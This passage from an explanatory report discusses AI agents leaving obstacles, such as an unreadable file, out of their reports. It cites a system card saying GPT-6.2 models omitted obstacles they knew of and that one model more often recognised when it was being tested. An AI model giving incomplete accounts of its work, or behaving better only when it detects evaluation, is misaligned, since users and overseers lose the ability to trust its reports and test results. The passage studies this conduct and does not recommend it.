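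A common reason for a list to be incomplete is that the agent could not open a file, so these tests are relevant even though they were not about lists. GPT-5 Pro's report about the unreadable Excel file of airport rankings is an example of the disclosure a user would want. The system card summary that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the obstacles as "known", so the models evidently had the information and left it out.

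According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, they may leave out obstacles more often in ordinary use than these results suggest. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time for reasons like this, and takes similar scores from a newer model as a sign of decline.

OpenAI also found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. So the models could report many of the obstacles but didn't by default. Instructions might also help the agents in MExAS, since nobody had asked them how complete their lists were. They should help much less when a model answers from memory, because it usually has no failed step to report.
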